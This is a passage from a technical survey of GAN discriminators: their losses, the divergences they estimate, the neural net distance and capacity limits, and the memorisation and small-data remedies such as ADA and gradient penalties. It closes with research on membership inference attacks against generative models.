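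A more accurate estimate also made the results worse. Stanczuk and colleagues used a method that closely approximated the distance between batches, and the generated faces were blurry. This distance compares images pixel by pixel, so it has much the same bias towards averages as squared error. A batch of blurred images, each at the centre of a cluster of photographs, was closer to the data on average than a batch of genuine photographs.

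*Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca et al., 2017) tested the parallel-lines case with the non-saturating loss. The generated points moved onto the line of real data, even though the Jensen–Shannon divergence has no useful gradient there. The fit was weaker in higher dimensions. The gradient penalty also improved ordinary GANs, which suggests that its benefit comes from restraining the discriminator rather than from the Wasserstein distance.

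Language models use a pairwise version, the Bradley–Terry loss, which statisticians devised for ranking from comparisons. Chi and colleagues show their discriminator a teacher's answer and a student's answer to the same prompt, and minimise

−log σ(s_teacher − s_student),

where σ is the function that turns a logit into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters. Ma and colleagues prove that the ideal score is again log(p/q), plus a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt and has no effect under GRPO. For answers A and B, the gap is still log 16.

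Chi and colleagues compared the pairwise loss with cross-entropy on one student with three billion parameters. On their main test set, GPT-4o gave the student an average score of 48.9 with the pairwise loss, 47.9 with cross-entropy and 47.5 with plain fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. Most of the gain over fine-tuning therefore depended on the choice of loss, at least for that student and grader.

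The table lists these losses alongside two other common ones, least squares and hinge, using the definitions in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Adversarial Losses* (Dong and Yang, 2019). Here s is the raw score, and D is the probability computed from it.

| Loss | What the discriminator maximises | What the generator minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | log D on real, log(1 − D) on generated | log(1 − D) |
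| Non-saturating | The same | −log D |
| Least squares | −(s − 1)² on real, −s² on generated | (s − 1)² |
| Hinge | min(0, s − 1) on real, min(0, −s − 1) on generated | −s |
| Wasserstein | s on real, −s on generated, with a limited slope | −s |
| Bradley–Terry | log σ(s_real − s_generated) for each pair | −s |

The hinge loss stops rewarding the discriminator once real examples score above 1 and generated ones below −1.

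### How these losses differ from a written formula

A discriminator needs no paired target. Even the Bradley–Terry loss, which matches answers by prompt, does not require the student to reproduce the teacher's answer. The logit gives an estimate of the ratio p/q from samples alone, so there is no need to calculate how probable an output is. A KL divergence would require that calculation, which is impractical for most image generators of this kind.

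Unlike squared error, a discriminator's loss also changes after every update. Suppose the student in the example improves until it gives A and B equally often. The ideal discriminator's score for A drops from 0.80 to 0.62, although answer A has not changed. When the student matches the teacher, the score falls to 0.50. The score can therefore fall while the student improves, so comparing scores from different moments reveals little about progress. Mixing older answers into the negatives (the generated examples that the discriminator learns to score low) would change the scores again.

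The shifting objective also affects the choice of optimiser. Arjovsky and colleagues found that training their critic sometimes became unstable with momentum, which carries part of each past update into the next. They attributed the instability to the changing loss and switched to an optimiser without momentum.

A more serious difference arises because no real discriminator is ideal. For any discriminator D,

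½ (V(D) + log 4) ≤ JS(p, q).

The left side is the discriminator's estimate of the divergence, and it is a lower bound on the true value. Training the discriminator raises the estimate towards that value. Poole and colleagues point out that when the generator then lowers the estimate, it may have reduced the true divergence or only loosened the bound.

The two-answer example shows how this can happen. Suppose the student already gives A 70 percent of the time, close to the teacher's 80, and the discriminator is ideal for that student. It scores A at 0.53 and B at 0.40, and the true divergence is 0.007. If the discriminator now stays fixed, the student minimizes its loss by giving A every time. The estimated divergence falls from 0.007 to −0.031, which looks like an improvement, but the true divergence rises more than tenfold to 0.075. Retraining the discriminator would expose the error if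 it has enough capacity to detect the difference. In that case, small student updates and frequent discriminator updates limit the damage.

At the ideal end point, p equals q, D is 0.5 for every output, and all the logits are zero. The discriminator then gives a dull photograph, a striking one and a perfect forgery the same score, whereas squared error at its minimum still ranks outputs by their distance from the target. A discriminator that has learned nothing also gives 0.5, so that value alone cannot show whether the generator has succeeded or the discriminator has failed.

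GRPO adds a complication as language models approach this point, because it divides by the spread of the scores in each group. If a group contains four A's and four B's, the A's get roughly +1 and the B's −1 whether the gap between their scores is 2.77 or 0.277. The student therefore learns which answer scored higher but hardly by how much. When the true differences are nearly zero, the division can amplify the discriminator's random errors.

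### Reading a discriminator as a distance

A divergence cannot be negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *GANs beyond divergence minimization*, argues that most practical generator losses don't meet these conditions, even with an ideal discriminator. At the end point, D should be 0.5, but the usual losses push the score of every generated image as high as possible. In the example above, the student that always answers A has a lower non-saturating loss (0.63) than a perfect student facing its ideal discriminator (0.69).

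The discriminator also stops being ideal as soon as the generator takes a step, unless the distributions already match. In practice, Jolicoeur-Martineau observed that the discriminator's objective rose after its own updates and became negative or very small after the generator's.

Jolicoeur-Martineau then built generator losses that are true divergences when the discriminator is ideal, for example by pulling the scores of generated images towards the midpoint instead of the maximum. On a synthetic dataset and on small photographs, most of them worked about as well as the usual losses. A loss evidently does not have to be a divergence to train a good generator. This agrees with the parallel-lines result of Fedus and colleagues. They prefer to describe training as a game that can reach its equilibrium by many routes, most of which do not reduce the divergence at every step.

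Huang, Berard and colleagues (2017) argue in *Parametric Adversarial Divergences are Good Task Losses for Generative Modeling* that the best score a given type of discriminator network can achieve is a measure in its own right, rather than a poor estimate of an ideal divergence. They consider it a better measure than the ideal divergence because it takes fewer examples to estimate and the network's design can direct it towards differences that matter. This answers the complaint about limited capacity but not the one about stale discriminators, because the measure still assumes the best discriminator of its type, which alternating updates do not produce.

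The loss curve from a training run is weak evidence of how close the generator is to the data. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the Jensen–Shannon estimate for ordinary GANs and found that it often stayed near its maximum of 0.69, or rose, while the images improved. The loss of their own weight-clipped critic fell as images improved, but they warned against comparing losses between critics of different designs, because each critic multiplies the distance by its own unknown constant. Stanczuk and colleagues found no such decline when the critic was trained with a gradient penalty, and concluded that the loss tracks the generator's performance relative to the critic.

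A sounder check is the held-out discriminator described earlier, trained from scratch on the outputs of a frozen generator, but its accuracy may be a poor measure of how much those outputs differ from real data. When Arjovsky and Bottou trained new discriminators against a frozen image generator, accuracy approached 100 percent, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates. This happened both when the generator had trained for one pass through the data and when it had trained for 25 and its images were remarkably good.

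## How the discriminator's design decides what it measures

Huang and colleagues trained the same generator against three types of discriminator, always with the gradient-penalty loss. The generator output one of 100 stored images at random, and training adjusted their pixels. With a linear discriminator, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, all 100 images turned into the average of the training digits. With a small densely connected network, most were blurry or unrecognisable. With a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, most were recognisable digits and none was blurry.

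The loss was the same in all three runs, so the type of discriminator network determined which errors the generator had to correct. A linear discriminator compares only the average real image with the average generated one. It can't penalize a generator that always produces the average real image, so training with a learned discriminator can allow the same blurry output as training with squared error.

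### The neural net distance

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, defined the quantity that such a discriminator measures and named it the neural net distance. Take a network design with p adjustable parameters and scores between 0 and 1. (Here p is a count, not the density p(x) used earlier.) The distance is

d = max over D of |average of D on real examples − average of D on generated examples|,

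where D ranges over every discriminator that the design can represent. A more general version passes each score through a function such as the logarithm first, which brings in the original GAN loss.

Suppose again that the real values are +1 and −1 with equal chance, and that the generator always outputs 0. Every linear discriminator gives the real and generated values the same average score, so d is 0. A single neuron that computes max(0, x) scores +1 as 1 and both 0 and −1 as 0. Its average scores are ½ for the real values and 0 for the generated ones, and no other single neuron of this kind does better, so d is ½. If D may be any function, it can score both real values 1 and the generated value 0, so d is 1, which is the total variation distance. By the accuracy formula given earlier, ½ + ½d, the three sets of discriminators reach 50, 75 and 100 percent on the same pair of distributions.

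### What a discriminator of limited size can miss

If the discriminator can be any function, the resulting distances are useless on samples of realistic size. Arora and colleagues considered two samples from the same high-dimensional normal distribution, scaled so that its points lie about 1 from the centre. Almost any two random points from it are about 1.4 apart, so the Wasserstein distance between the samples stays above 1 unless they are exponentially large in the number of dimensions, even though the true distance is zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the samples is log 2, its maximum. By either measure, a generator that had memorised the training images would score perfectly, and one that matched the true distribution would score poorly.

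The neural net distance behaves much better. Arora and colleagues proved that the distance between two samples of m examples each is very probably within ε of the true distance once m exceeds a constant times

p log(p/ε) / ε².

(The full bound also includes the range of the scores and, inside the logarithm, how quickly they change with the parameters.)

The proof starts with a single discriminator, fixed before the sample is drawn. The chance that its average score on m examples differs from its true average by more than ε falls roughly as exp(−ε²m). Training, however, picks the discriminator after the sample is drawn, so the two averages must be close for every possible discriminator at once. There are infinitely many, but a tiny change in the parameters hardly changes the scores, so it is enough to check a fine grid of parameter settings. With k values for each of the p parameters, the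 grid has about k^p points. The chance of an error larger than ε at one or more of them is at most k^p times the chance for a single discriminator. This becomes negligible when m is larger than (p log k)/ε², which is the bound.

The same theorem implies that a generator that can output only the m images in one such sample is within a neural net distance of ε from the real distribution, so no discriminator of that design can reliably separate the two. For a million parameters and ε = 0.1, m is about 10⁸, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the best discriminator's accuracy is at most 55 percent. Faces vary in expression, hair, pose and lighting, with far more possible combinations than 10⁸ images can cover. Showing the discriminator more real photographs would not help, because the limit comes from its number of parameters. The m images need not be training images, so a search for copies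 might not reveal the problem.

The theorem shows that a discriminator can miss a loss of variety, but not whether training causes one. Arora and Zhang tested this using the birthday paradox in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017). In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. Likewise, if a generator produces N distinct images with equal probability, a batch of roughly √N will probably contain a repeat. Arora and Zhang generated batches of faces, used a program to find the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and checked those pairs for duplicates by eye.

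DCGAN, then a standard image generator, repeated a face in at least half of all batches of about 400. That suggests it could produce no more than about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the roughly 200,000 photographs in its training set. ALI, a variant that also learns to map images back to the generator's random inputs, needed batches of about 1,000 to produce repeats, which suggests about a million distinct faces. A different generator, trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, produced repeats in batches of only 50 for cars and frogs. The repeated images were not copies of training photographs. The test can underestimate the number of distinct images if a generator produces a few of them much more often than the rest, though that is also a loss of variety.

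Arora and Zhang then varied the size of DCGAN's discriminator. The estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. This growth fits the theorem that the number of images needed to pass the discriminator is nearly proportional to p. They called the experiment a crude first test, and it covered only one design.

In *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018) suspected poor optimisation instead. They pointed out that a well-trained discriminator can often still tell a GAN's images from real ones, as Arjovsky and Bottou also found. The theorem describes a generator whose images the best available discriminator can barely tell from real ones. If a discriminator of ordinary size can do so easily, the generator has not reached that point, and something other than limited capacity must explain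 at least part of the missing variety.

Bai and colleagues also proved that a small discriminator can guarantee variety if its design suits the generator. For example, some generators are invertible networks, meaning that each output comes from exactly one input. For these they designed a discriminator with one more layer than the generator, and showed that, up to constants and other factors,

(Wasserstein distance)² ≤ neural net distance ≤ Wasserstein distance.

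A neural net distance of 0.01 then implies a Wasserstein distance of at most about 0.1, which rules out a serious loss of variety. This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' result, because an invertible generator spreads its outputs over the whole space and cannot produce a fixed list of images. The discriminator only has to detect failures that its own generator could produce. However, the main results assume that some generator of the chosen type could reproduce the real data exactly. Bai and colleagues doubted that invertible networks can do this, and extended the proof to some generators whose outputs lie on a thin surface.

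A guarantee of this kind probably isn't possible for generators in general. In *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) used the pseudorandom generator, a procedure from cryptography that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random string. Most long strings never appear in its output, because there are far fewer short strings to start from.

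If a widely accepted cryptographic assumption holds, some small, shallow generator networks can fool every discriminator of practical size (formally, polynomial size) even though their outputs are far from the target distribution in Wasserstein distance. This remains true with unlimited data, and even when another generator could match the target exactly. Chen and colleagues built such a generator and found that a discriminator trained by standard methods could not distinguish its output from random numbers. A perfect score against a discriminator therefore may not prove that a generator matches its target. But a hand-built example is little evidence of how often ordinary training goes wrong.

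### The case for a restricted discriminator

People who look at generated images may not care about a difference that no practical network can detect. Arora and colleagues observed that a small neural net distance could be enough to make images look realistic if the human visual system also has moderate capacity. Huang and colleagues go further and prefer a restricted discriminator's best score, which they call a parametric divergence, to the unrestricted distance.

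Huang and colleagues drew an analogy with predicting a string of 20 yes-or-no labels. A loss that gives credit only when all 20 are right treats each of the 2²⁰ possible strings, about a million, as a separate case. In one theoretical analysis, learning with this loss requires on the order of 2²⁰/ε² examples. A loss that counts the wrong labels gives partial credit, and under some conditions it requires only on the order of 20/ε². Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this result is not straightforward to extend to image generation, but the similar intuition is that a less strict objective can be much easier to learn from.

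For generative models, they compared how many examples it takes to estimate each distance to within ε. A parametric divergence needs on the order of p/ε², following Arora and colleagues, while the unrestricted Wasserstein distance needs on the order of 1/ε^(d+1), where d is now the number of dimensions in the data. With ε = 0.1, ten dimensions and a million parameters, and ignoring constants,

p/ε² = 10⁶ × 10² = 10⁸, and 1/ε^(d+1) = 10¹¹.

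The unrestricted distance needs a thousand times as many examples because a sample is close to its distribution in Wasserstein distance only if most of the distribution's points have a sample point nearby. Filling a ten-dimensional cube at a spacing of 0.1 takes 10¹⁰ points. The two formulas give the same number in seven dimensions, and the unrestricted distance needs less data in fewer than seven. Images have far more than seven pixels, though their content may vary in far fewer ways than the pixel count suggests.

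These figures are upper bounds, as Huang and colleagues point out, and a generator can sometimes learn from a poor estimate. One they trained on a smoothed version of the unrestricted Wasserstein distance produced decent, if blurry, handwritten digits but nothing meaningful on small colour photographs. A guarantee for the restricted distance also requires more data than many projects have. At ε = 0.1, 200,000 photographs meet the p/ε² requirement only for a discriminator with about 2,000 parameters or fewer.

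Huang and colleagues then ran two tests, each comparing a GAN with a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE compresses each image into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct it, typically using a fixed loss that compares pixels. The first test used 1,585 images of handwritten figure eights at 512 × 512, randomly stretched for variety. The strokes are so thin that two eights hardly overlap, which makes pixel-by-pixel comparison uninformative. With nearly identical network designs, the GAN produced crisp eights at every resolution tested, while the VAE's large images were blurry and grey, and some looked like two eights averaged together.

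In the second test, each training image showed five handwritten digits that added up to 25. Of the 100,000 possible five-digit sequences, 5,631 have that sum, and Huang and colleagues held out a fifth of those from training. They then used a digit classifier to identify the digits in the generated images and added them up. The GAN's sums clustered around 25, though many were wrong, while the VAE's were more scattered and not centred on 25. The GAN also produced more of the valid sequences, including the held-out ones, than the VAE or a baseline that drew each digit independently. Huang and colleagues could not explain why the VAE did worse than that baseline.

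A person could easily write a formula to check the sum, but the discriminator gave the generator at least some pressure towards the correct sum without one. The tests are weaker evidence for the restriction itself, because a VAE differs from a GAN in more than how strict its objective is, and its loss has its own bias towards blur. The failed attempt with the unrestricted Wasserstein distance is closer to a direct comparison.

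### Discriminating against generalising

The restricted distance needs fewer examples partly because it measures less. An error of 0.1 is easier to achieve on a distance that ignores most differences between distributions than on one that includes them all. In *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) analysed this trade-off between telling distributions apart and generalising from limited examples.

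A distance of exactly zero implies that two distributions are equal even if each discriminator is a single neuron, provided that the neuron is nonlinear and its parameters can vary freely. If every such neuron has the same average output on both distributions, then so does every weighted sum of neurons. These sums can approximate any continuous function, so every continuous function also has the same average on both distributions, which means the distributions are equal.

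Training rarely reduces the distance to exactly zero, however, and a small distance may not show that the distributions are close. Zhang and colleagues compared the single-neuron distance with the bounded Lipschitz distance, which allows every function whose size and slope stay below fixed limits. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a single-neuron distance of 0.01 guarantees a bounded Lipschitz distance of no more than 0.1 in one dimension and no more than about 0.5 in ten. Larger discriminators give stronger guarantees because they can represent more of the functions that might reveal a difference.

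The price appears in their bound on how well the trained generator does on the full distribution:

excess distance ≤ 2R + C/√m + optimisation error.

The excess is how much farther the trained generator is from the real data than the best available generator. C depends on the range of the scores and the confidence required. R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how closely the best discriminator can match random +1 or −1 labels on the m examples. A larger set of discriminators can match random labels better, which raises R, while more data lowers it. The generator's size does not appear in the bound because the discriminators define both the training objective and the measure of success. If success is measured by KL divergence instead, a larger generator also needs a larger set of discriminators.

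Recent theory has refined this account. The review *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) still divides a GAN's error into parts due to the generator's capacity, the discriminator's capacity and the finite sample. *A Statistical Learning Perspective on Semi-dual Adversarial Neural Optimal Transport Solvers* (2025) lists later extensions, including lower bounds on the error and results for sets of smoother discriminators.

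Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the discriminator. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) presents the discriminator network as an approximation to the full set of functions that defines the Wasserstein distance, a view that Huang and colleagues reject. *Theoretical Analysis of Measure Consistency Regularization for Partially Observed Data* (2026) instead adopts the neural net distance as a metric in its own right for learning from incomplete data, partly because it is practical to compute.

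### In what sense "metric-free"?

A discriminator of any size can compare only the information it receives. Li and colleagues state this as a condition of Turing learning. If the classifiers receive only part of the behaviour, the method cannot learn characteristics that don't affect that part. Their classifiers received only forward and turning speeds. A signal light on the robot would not have affected either speed, so a replica with its light permanently off could still have received the highest score.

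Removing one of the two inputs would have hidden part of the motion. If the classifiers received only forward speed, and the genuine robots and the replicas moved in separate groups, no classifier could learn which way the robots turn, however many parameters or recordings it had. Swapping the left and right wheel speeds of every replica would mirror the swarm's motion, with each robot circling the other way, but the distribution of forward speeds would stay the same. Inputs that include too much can also do harm, since a discriminator may rely on features that have nothing to do with the task.

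Li and colleagues call Turing learning "metric-free" because nobody has to define in advance how to measure the similarity between two behaviours. They add that the search produces classifiers as a by-product, and that these are themselves metrics. This approach helps when people don't know what to measure. They cite a study in which human observers could tell real shoals of fish from simulated ones, even though the simulation matched the data on the predefined measures.

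The method still depends on a metric that people choose indirectly. Li and colleagues decided which speeds to record, for how long, and what kind of network would classify them. *Graph-Informed Adversarial Modeling* (2026) describes how the set of permitted discriminators determines which distance training minimises and which differences it emphasises. The neural net distance is only a pseudometric, because it can be zero for two different distributions, as it was for the linear discriminator that could not separate ±1 from 0.

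Li and colleagues checked their results with fixed formulas that measured the error in each wheel speed and how tightly the swarm gathered. They could calculate the first only because they had programmed the robots and knew the true speeds. Researchers who apply the method to real fish will have no true values to compare against, so they will need another measure to find out what their classifiers missed.

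## Discriminators that memorise their training examples

A discriminator may also rely on details that identify individual training photographs. Training reuses the same real photographs many times, while the generator supplies new images for every batch. A large discriminator can therefore lower its loss by learning to recognise the training photographs and scoring everything else as generated, including real photographs from outside the training set.

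### Why finite datasets are easy to separate

Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, note that a set of real images and a set of generated ones almost never share an image, even if both come from the same distribution. A flexible enough discriminator can therefore give every training image a 1 and every generated image a 0, when the ideal discriminator would give them all 0.5. This is why the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two finite samples is at its maximum even when their distributions match. Thanh-Tung and colleagues proved that a network with a single hidden layer can separate the two sets. They estimated that it needs up to hundreds of millions of parameters for real datasets, which is comparable to discriminators in use.

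A model trained on squared error can also memorise, reproducing its training targets exactly and predicting badly elsewhere. But squared error is a fixed formula, so computing it on new examples reveals the failure. When a discriminator memorises, the objective becomes faulty, and the generator has no other source of correction.

### Training on smaller datasets

Karras, Aittala and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020) by training StyleGAN2, then one of the best generators, on subsets of different sizes taken from large datasets. Their main dataset was FFHQ, which contains 70,000 photographs of faces. They measured quality by FID (lower is better), always comparing 50,000 generated images with all the available photographs, including those left out of training.

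In every run, FID fell at first but eventually began to rise, and the rise came earlier with less training data. The discriminator's scores for real and generated images initially overlapped but kept drifting apart, and FID began to rise at about the point where too little overlap remained.

The discriminator's accuracy on a validation set of photographs also fell, and its scores for them became similar to its scores for generated images. This is the best evidence of memorisation, because a discriminator that had only become good at detecting fakes would still have classified new photographs as real. Its gradients also became cruder and depended on a handful of features, so the generator could produce images that were nonsensical in other respects.

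In *Deceive D*, Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021) later trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of the same faces. Its FID was 3.9 with all 70,000 photographs and rose to 27.7 with 7,000, 37.8 with 5,000 and 86.4 with 1,000.

Karras and colleagues tried using a smaller discriminator, but it still overfitted and the results generally got worse. This happened even though the capacity theorem in the previous section requires fewer examples when the discriminator has fewer parameters.

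### Adaptive augmentation

Karras and colleagues instead adapted augmentation, the standard remedy for overfitting in image classifiers. Their method, adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), applies random distortions to both real and generated images before they reach the discriminator, including during generator updates. A photograph then looks different each time, which makes it harder to memorise. The final version has 12 transformations, including flips, rotations, shifts and colour changes, and applies each with the same probability α. Even at α = 0.2, about 7 percent of images receive none of them.

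The best strength depends on the amount of data. With 2,000 photographs strong augmentation worked best, but with 140,000 (the full set plus mirror images) every kind of augmentation made the results worse. Karras and colleagues therefore looked for a measure of overfitting that could set α during training. One candidate uses a validation set:

r_v = (average score on training images − average score on validation images) / (average score on training images − average score on generated images).

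The scores are logits. The value of r_v is 0 when validation photographs score like training photographs and 1 when they score like generated images. If training photographs average 2, validation photographs −1 and generated images −2, r_v is 3/4.

Setting photographs aside for validation is costly when there are few to begin with, so they preferred a measure that needs only the training images:

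r_t = average sign of the logit on training images.

Each training photograph counts as +1 if the discriminator classifies it as real and −1 if it classifies it as generated. The target for the average, r_t, is 0.6, which corresponds to classifying 80 percent of the photographs as real. The probability α starts at zero. After every four batches, the program raises α by a fixed step if r_t is above 0.6 and lowers it, but never below zero, if r_t is under 0.6. The step size lets α rise from 0 to 1 over about 500,000 images.

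This rule did better than the best fixed α found by search, because a fixed value tended to be too strong early in training and too weak later. The table gives FID for StyleGAN2 trained from scratch on other datasets.

| Dataset | Training images | FID without ADA | FID with ADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetFaces (faces in works of art) | 1,336 | 57.3 | 18.2 |
| BreCaHAD (breast cancer tissue) | 1,944 | 97.7 | 15.7 |
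| AFHQ Dog | 4,739 | 19.4 | 7.4 |
| AFHQ Cat | 5,153 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, with category labels) | 50,000 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

FID is biased when there are few real images, so Karras and colleagues also calculated the kernel inception distance, a related measure without that bias. On MetFaces, the kernel inception distance fell from 0.036 to 0.002. The gain on CIFAR-10 suggests that a discriminator can overfit even 50,000 photographs.

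### How augmentations leak into the outputs

If developers augment only the real photographs, the generator learns to reproduce the augmentations, such as rotation, in its own images. Augmenting both real and generated images avoids this, but only under a certain condition.

Suppose that every real face is upright and that the augmentation, with probability α, turns an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, each equally likely. If a share u of the images was upright beforehand, the share afterwards is

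(1 − α)u + α/4.

At α = 1, a quarter of the images end up upright whatever u was, so the discriminator can't distinguish a generator that produces only sideways faces from one that produces only upright faces. At α = 0.8, 40 percent of the upright generator's images end up upright, compared with 20 percent of the sideways generator's, so the discriminator can still distinguish them.

In general, an augmentation cannot leak if its effect on the distribution of images is invertible, meaning that two distributions have the same augmented version only if they were the same before augmentation. Individual images need not be recoverable. For example, an augmentation that blacks out 90 percent of images satisfies the condition, because the remaining 10 percent still show the original distribution. Karras and colleagues proved that many common augmentations satisfy it as long as training sometimes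 skips them.

In practice, α needs a safety margin, because a discriminator trained on finite samples can miss a small difference. In the rotation experiment by Karras and colleagues, the faces always came out upright when α stayed below about 0.85, and they advise keeping it below 0.8. With only 2,000 photographs, the feedback rule raised α past that limit, and FID had already begun to worsen when α was about 0.5.

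They also found leaks in an earlier method, balanced consistency regularisation, which penalises the discriminator for changing its score when an image shifts slightly. The discriminator learns to ignore such shifts, so the generator can produce shifted images without being penalised.

### Gradient penalties

Memorisation can also make a discriminator's slope extremely steep. Thanh-Tung and colleagues consider one real image and one generated image that approaches it. If the discriminator keeps their scores at least ε apart, its average slope between them is at least

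ε / (distance between the images),

which grows without limit as they get closer. A generator's update averages the gradients over a batch, so one enormous gradient can dominate and pull many generated images towards the same training photograph. The outputs then lose variety.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss equal to λ times the average squared slope at random points on the lines between real and generated images. They argue that penalising the slope only at the images is not enough, because a memorising discriminator can be flat at every training image and still change steeply between them. The earlier penalty that pulls the slope towards 1 also allows memorisation, since images lie so far apart that even a gentle slope can produce a large difference in score.

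In a test on handwritten digits, the discriminator received five updates for each generator update, which encourages overfitting. The generator produced recognisable digits after 1,000 rounds with the proposed penalty, but learned nothing in 10,000 rounds with the other penalties or with no penalty.

Developers nevertheless commonly use R1, which penalises the discriminator's slope at real images only. *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) turns a diffusion model into a one-step generator and reports that R1 prevented overfitting and improved results significantly. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) stabilises a discriminator with billions of parameters using an approximation of R1 that takes less computation. The approximation adds slight noise to each real video and penalises the squared change in the discriminator's score. R1 may help despite the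 theoretical objection because ordinary training usually stops short of a perfect fit. But it isn't a complete remedy, since Karras and colleagues observed the overfitting in StyleGAN2, which already included R1.

### Generated images as real, and pretrained features

Jiang and colleagues limit the discriminator's confidence by deliberately mislabelling some of its examples. Their method, adaptive pseudo augmentation (APA), replaces some of the real photographs in each batch with generated images labelled as real. It sets the proportion by much the same feedback rule as ADA. If the average proportion is δ, the ideal discriminator becomes

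D*(x) = ((1 − δ)p(x) + δq(x)) / ((1 − δ)p(x) + (1 + δ)q(x)),

where p and q are again the real and generated densities. An image that only the generator could produce has p(x) = 0, so its ideal score is δ/(1 + δ), or one third when δ is 0.5, instead of zero. When the distributions match, the score is still one half, so the mislabelling does not change the ideal end point.

With 5,000 training faces, APA reduced StyleGAN2's FID from 37.8 to 13.2. ADA alone reduced it to 11.4, and the two together reduced it to 8.4. Two older ways of restraining a discriminator did far worse. Lowering the target for real images from 1 to 0.9 reduced FID only to 34.0, and adding noise to the images raised it to 41.0. With all 70,000 faces, APA improved FID slightly, from 3.9 to 3.7, while ADA made it slightly worse.

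Another approach is to add discriminators whose parameters are mostly frozen. In *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that a discriminator trained on 1,000 faces still overfitted with ADA, as its performance on validation photographs showed. They added further discriminators, each made of a frozen vision network and a small trainable head. The vision network had been trained on other, much larger datasets, and because it was frozen it could not memorise these faces. Only the head could, and it had far fewer parameters than the network. The table gives their FID results on FFHQ.

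| Training images | StyleGAN2 | With ADA | With ADA and three pretrained discriminators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62.2 | 19.6 | 10.6 |
| 2,000 | 42.6 | 16.1 | 8.2 |
| 10,000 | 16.1 | 8.4 | 5.9 |

On 1,000 photographs of cats the improvement was larger, from an FID of 41.1 with ADA to 12.2. FID is computed from the features of a pretrained network, so a discriminator built on similar features might improve the score more than the images. Kumari and colleagues excluded Inception, the network FID uses, from their candidates, which reduces that risk but does not remove it.

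The pretrained features had to be frozen, because a pretrained network that could adjust all its parameters overfitted and overwhelmed the generator. Training diverged when only the pretrained discriminators were used, so the original discriminator was also necessary.

### Which remedies hold up

De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, tested ADA and DiffAugment, a similar method without the feedback rule, on much smaller datasets. On 1,127 images of faces, ADA reduced StyleGAN2's FID from 184.0 to 16.7, and DiffAugment to 42.8. With 119 images, ADA reduced the FID from 207.9 to 37.7, but the outputs visibly lacked variety.

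Augmentation makes memorisation harder but cannot add the variety that a tiny dataset lacks, and neither method worked well on more complex pictures. On 120 images of scenes and objects, ADA lowered FID only from 274.1 to 234.0, and the outputs were little more than patches of colour. On the 119 faces, DiffAugment made BigGAN, another image generator, perform worse, raising its FID from 279.0 to 390.6.

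Data augmentation can also conflict with newer training methods. *Revisiting Diffusion Models* found that DiffAugment gave poor results, possibly because the diffusion model had already trained on augmented images. Of the remedies compared here, gradient penalties and frozen features have carried over best to these newer methods.

*Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset of about 60,000 images to test whether a discriminator could improve finished diffusion models. The discriminators classified images using frozen pretrained features, and the generators trained on both their original diffusion loss and the adversarial loss. Compared with a control that continued training without a discriminator, one model's FID fell from 33.3 to 28.6, and its recall, which measures how much of the real images' variety the outputs cover, rose from 0.36 to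 0.41.

Lin and colleagues also compared each output with its most similar training image. Adding the discriminator left the average similarity at 0.586 and lowered the highest from 0.943 to 0.929. This is good evidence that the generator did not start copying, though it does not directly test whether the discriminator memorised. The similarity scores also came from DINOv2, a vision network used in some of the discriminators. Training was stable without an ordinary discriminator, unlike in Kumari and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the diffusion loss constrained the generator.

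The evidence from other recent methods is harder to interpret. *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a discriminator to correct a diffusion model's samples and attributes a loss of quality on CIFAR-10 to overfitting. But it reports that FID worsened as the training set grew from 500 images to 50,000, whereas FID should have improved if memorisation were the cause.

### Identifying the training examples

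A discriminator that scores its training examples higher than other real ones can reveal which examples it was trained on. *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (2023) identifies this gap as what makes membership inference attacks possible. These attacks try to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. That fact alone can be sensitive, for instance if all the records come from patients with one disease.

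In *LOGAN*, Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017) carried out the first attacks to identify a generative model's training examples, using faces, everyday objects and medical images of eyes. An attacker with access to the discriminator scores every candidate image and labels the n highest-scoring ones as training examples, where n is the size of the training set. *LOGAN* reports that this identified the training examples with 100 percent success.

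Only the generator is needed to make images, so developers can withhold the discriminator. Hayes and colleagues therefore also trained a new GAN on the target generator's outputs and ranked the candidates with its discriminator. In the best case, attacks without access to the model's internals recovered over 80 percent of the training set. The defences the researchers tried either failed or seriously harmed image quality or the stability of training.

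The attack does not work on every GAN. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music*, Chow, Samiullah and colleagues (2025) ranked pieces of music by the scores of a discriminator from MuseGAN, a music generator. This method identified 50.4 percent of the training examples, about what random guessing would achieve, since about half the candidates were training examples.

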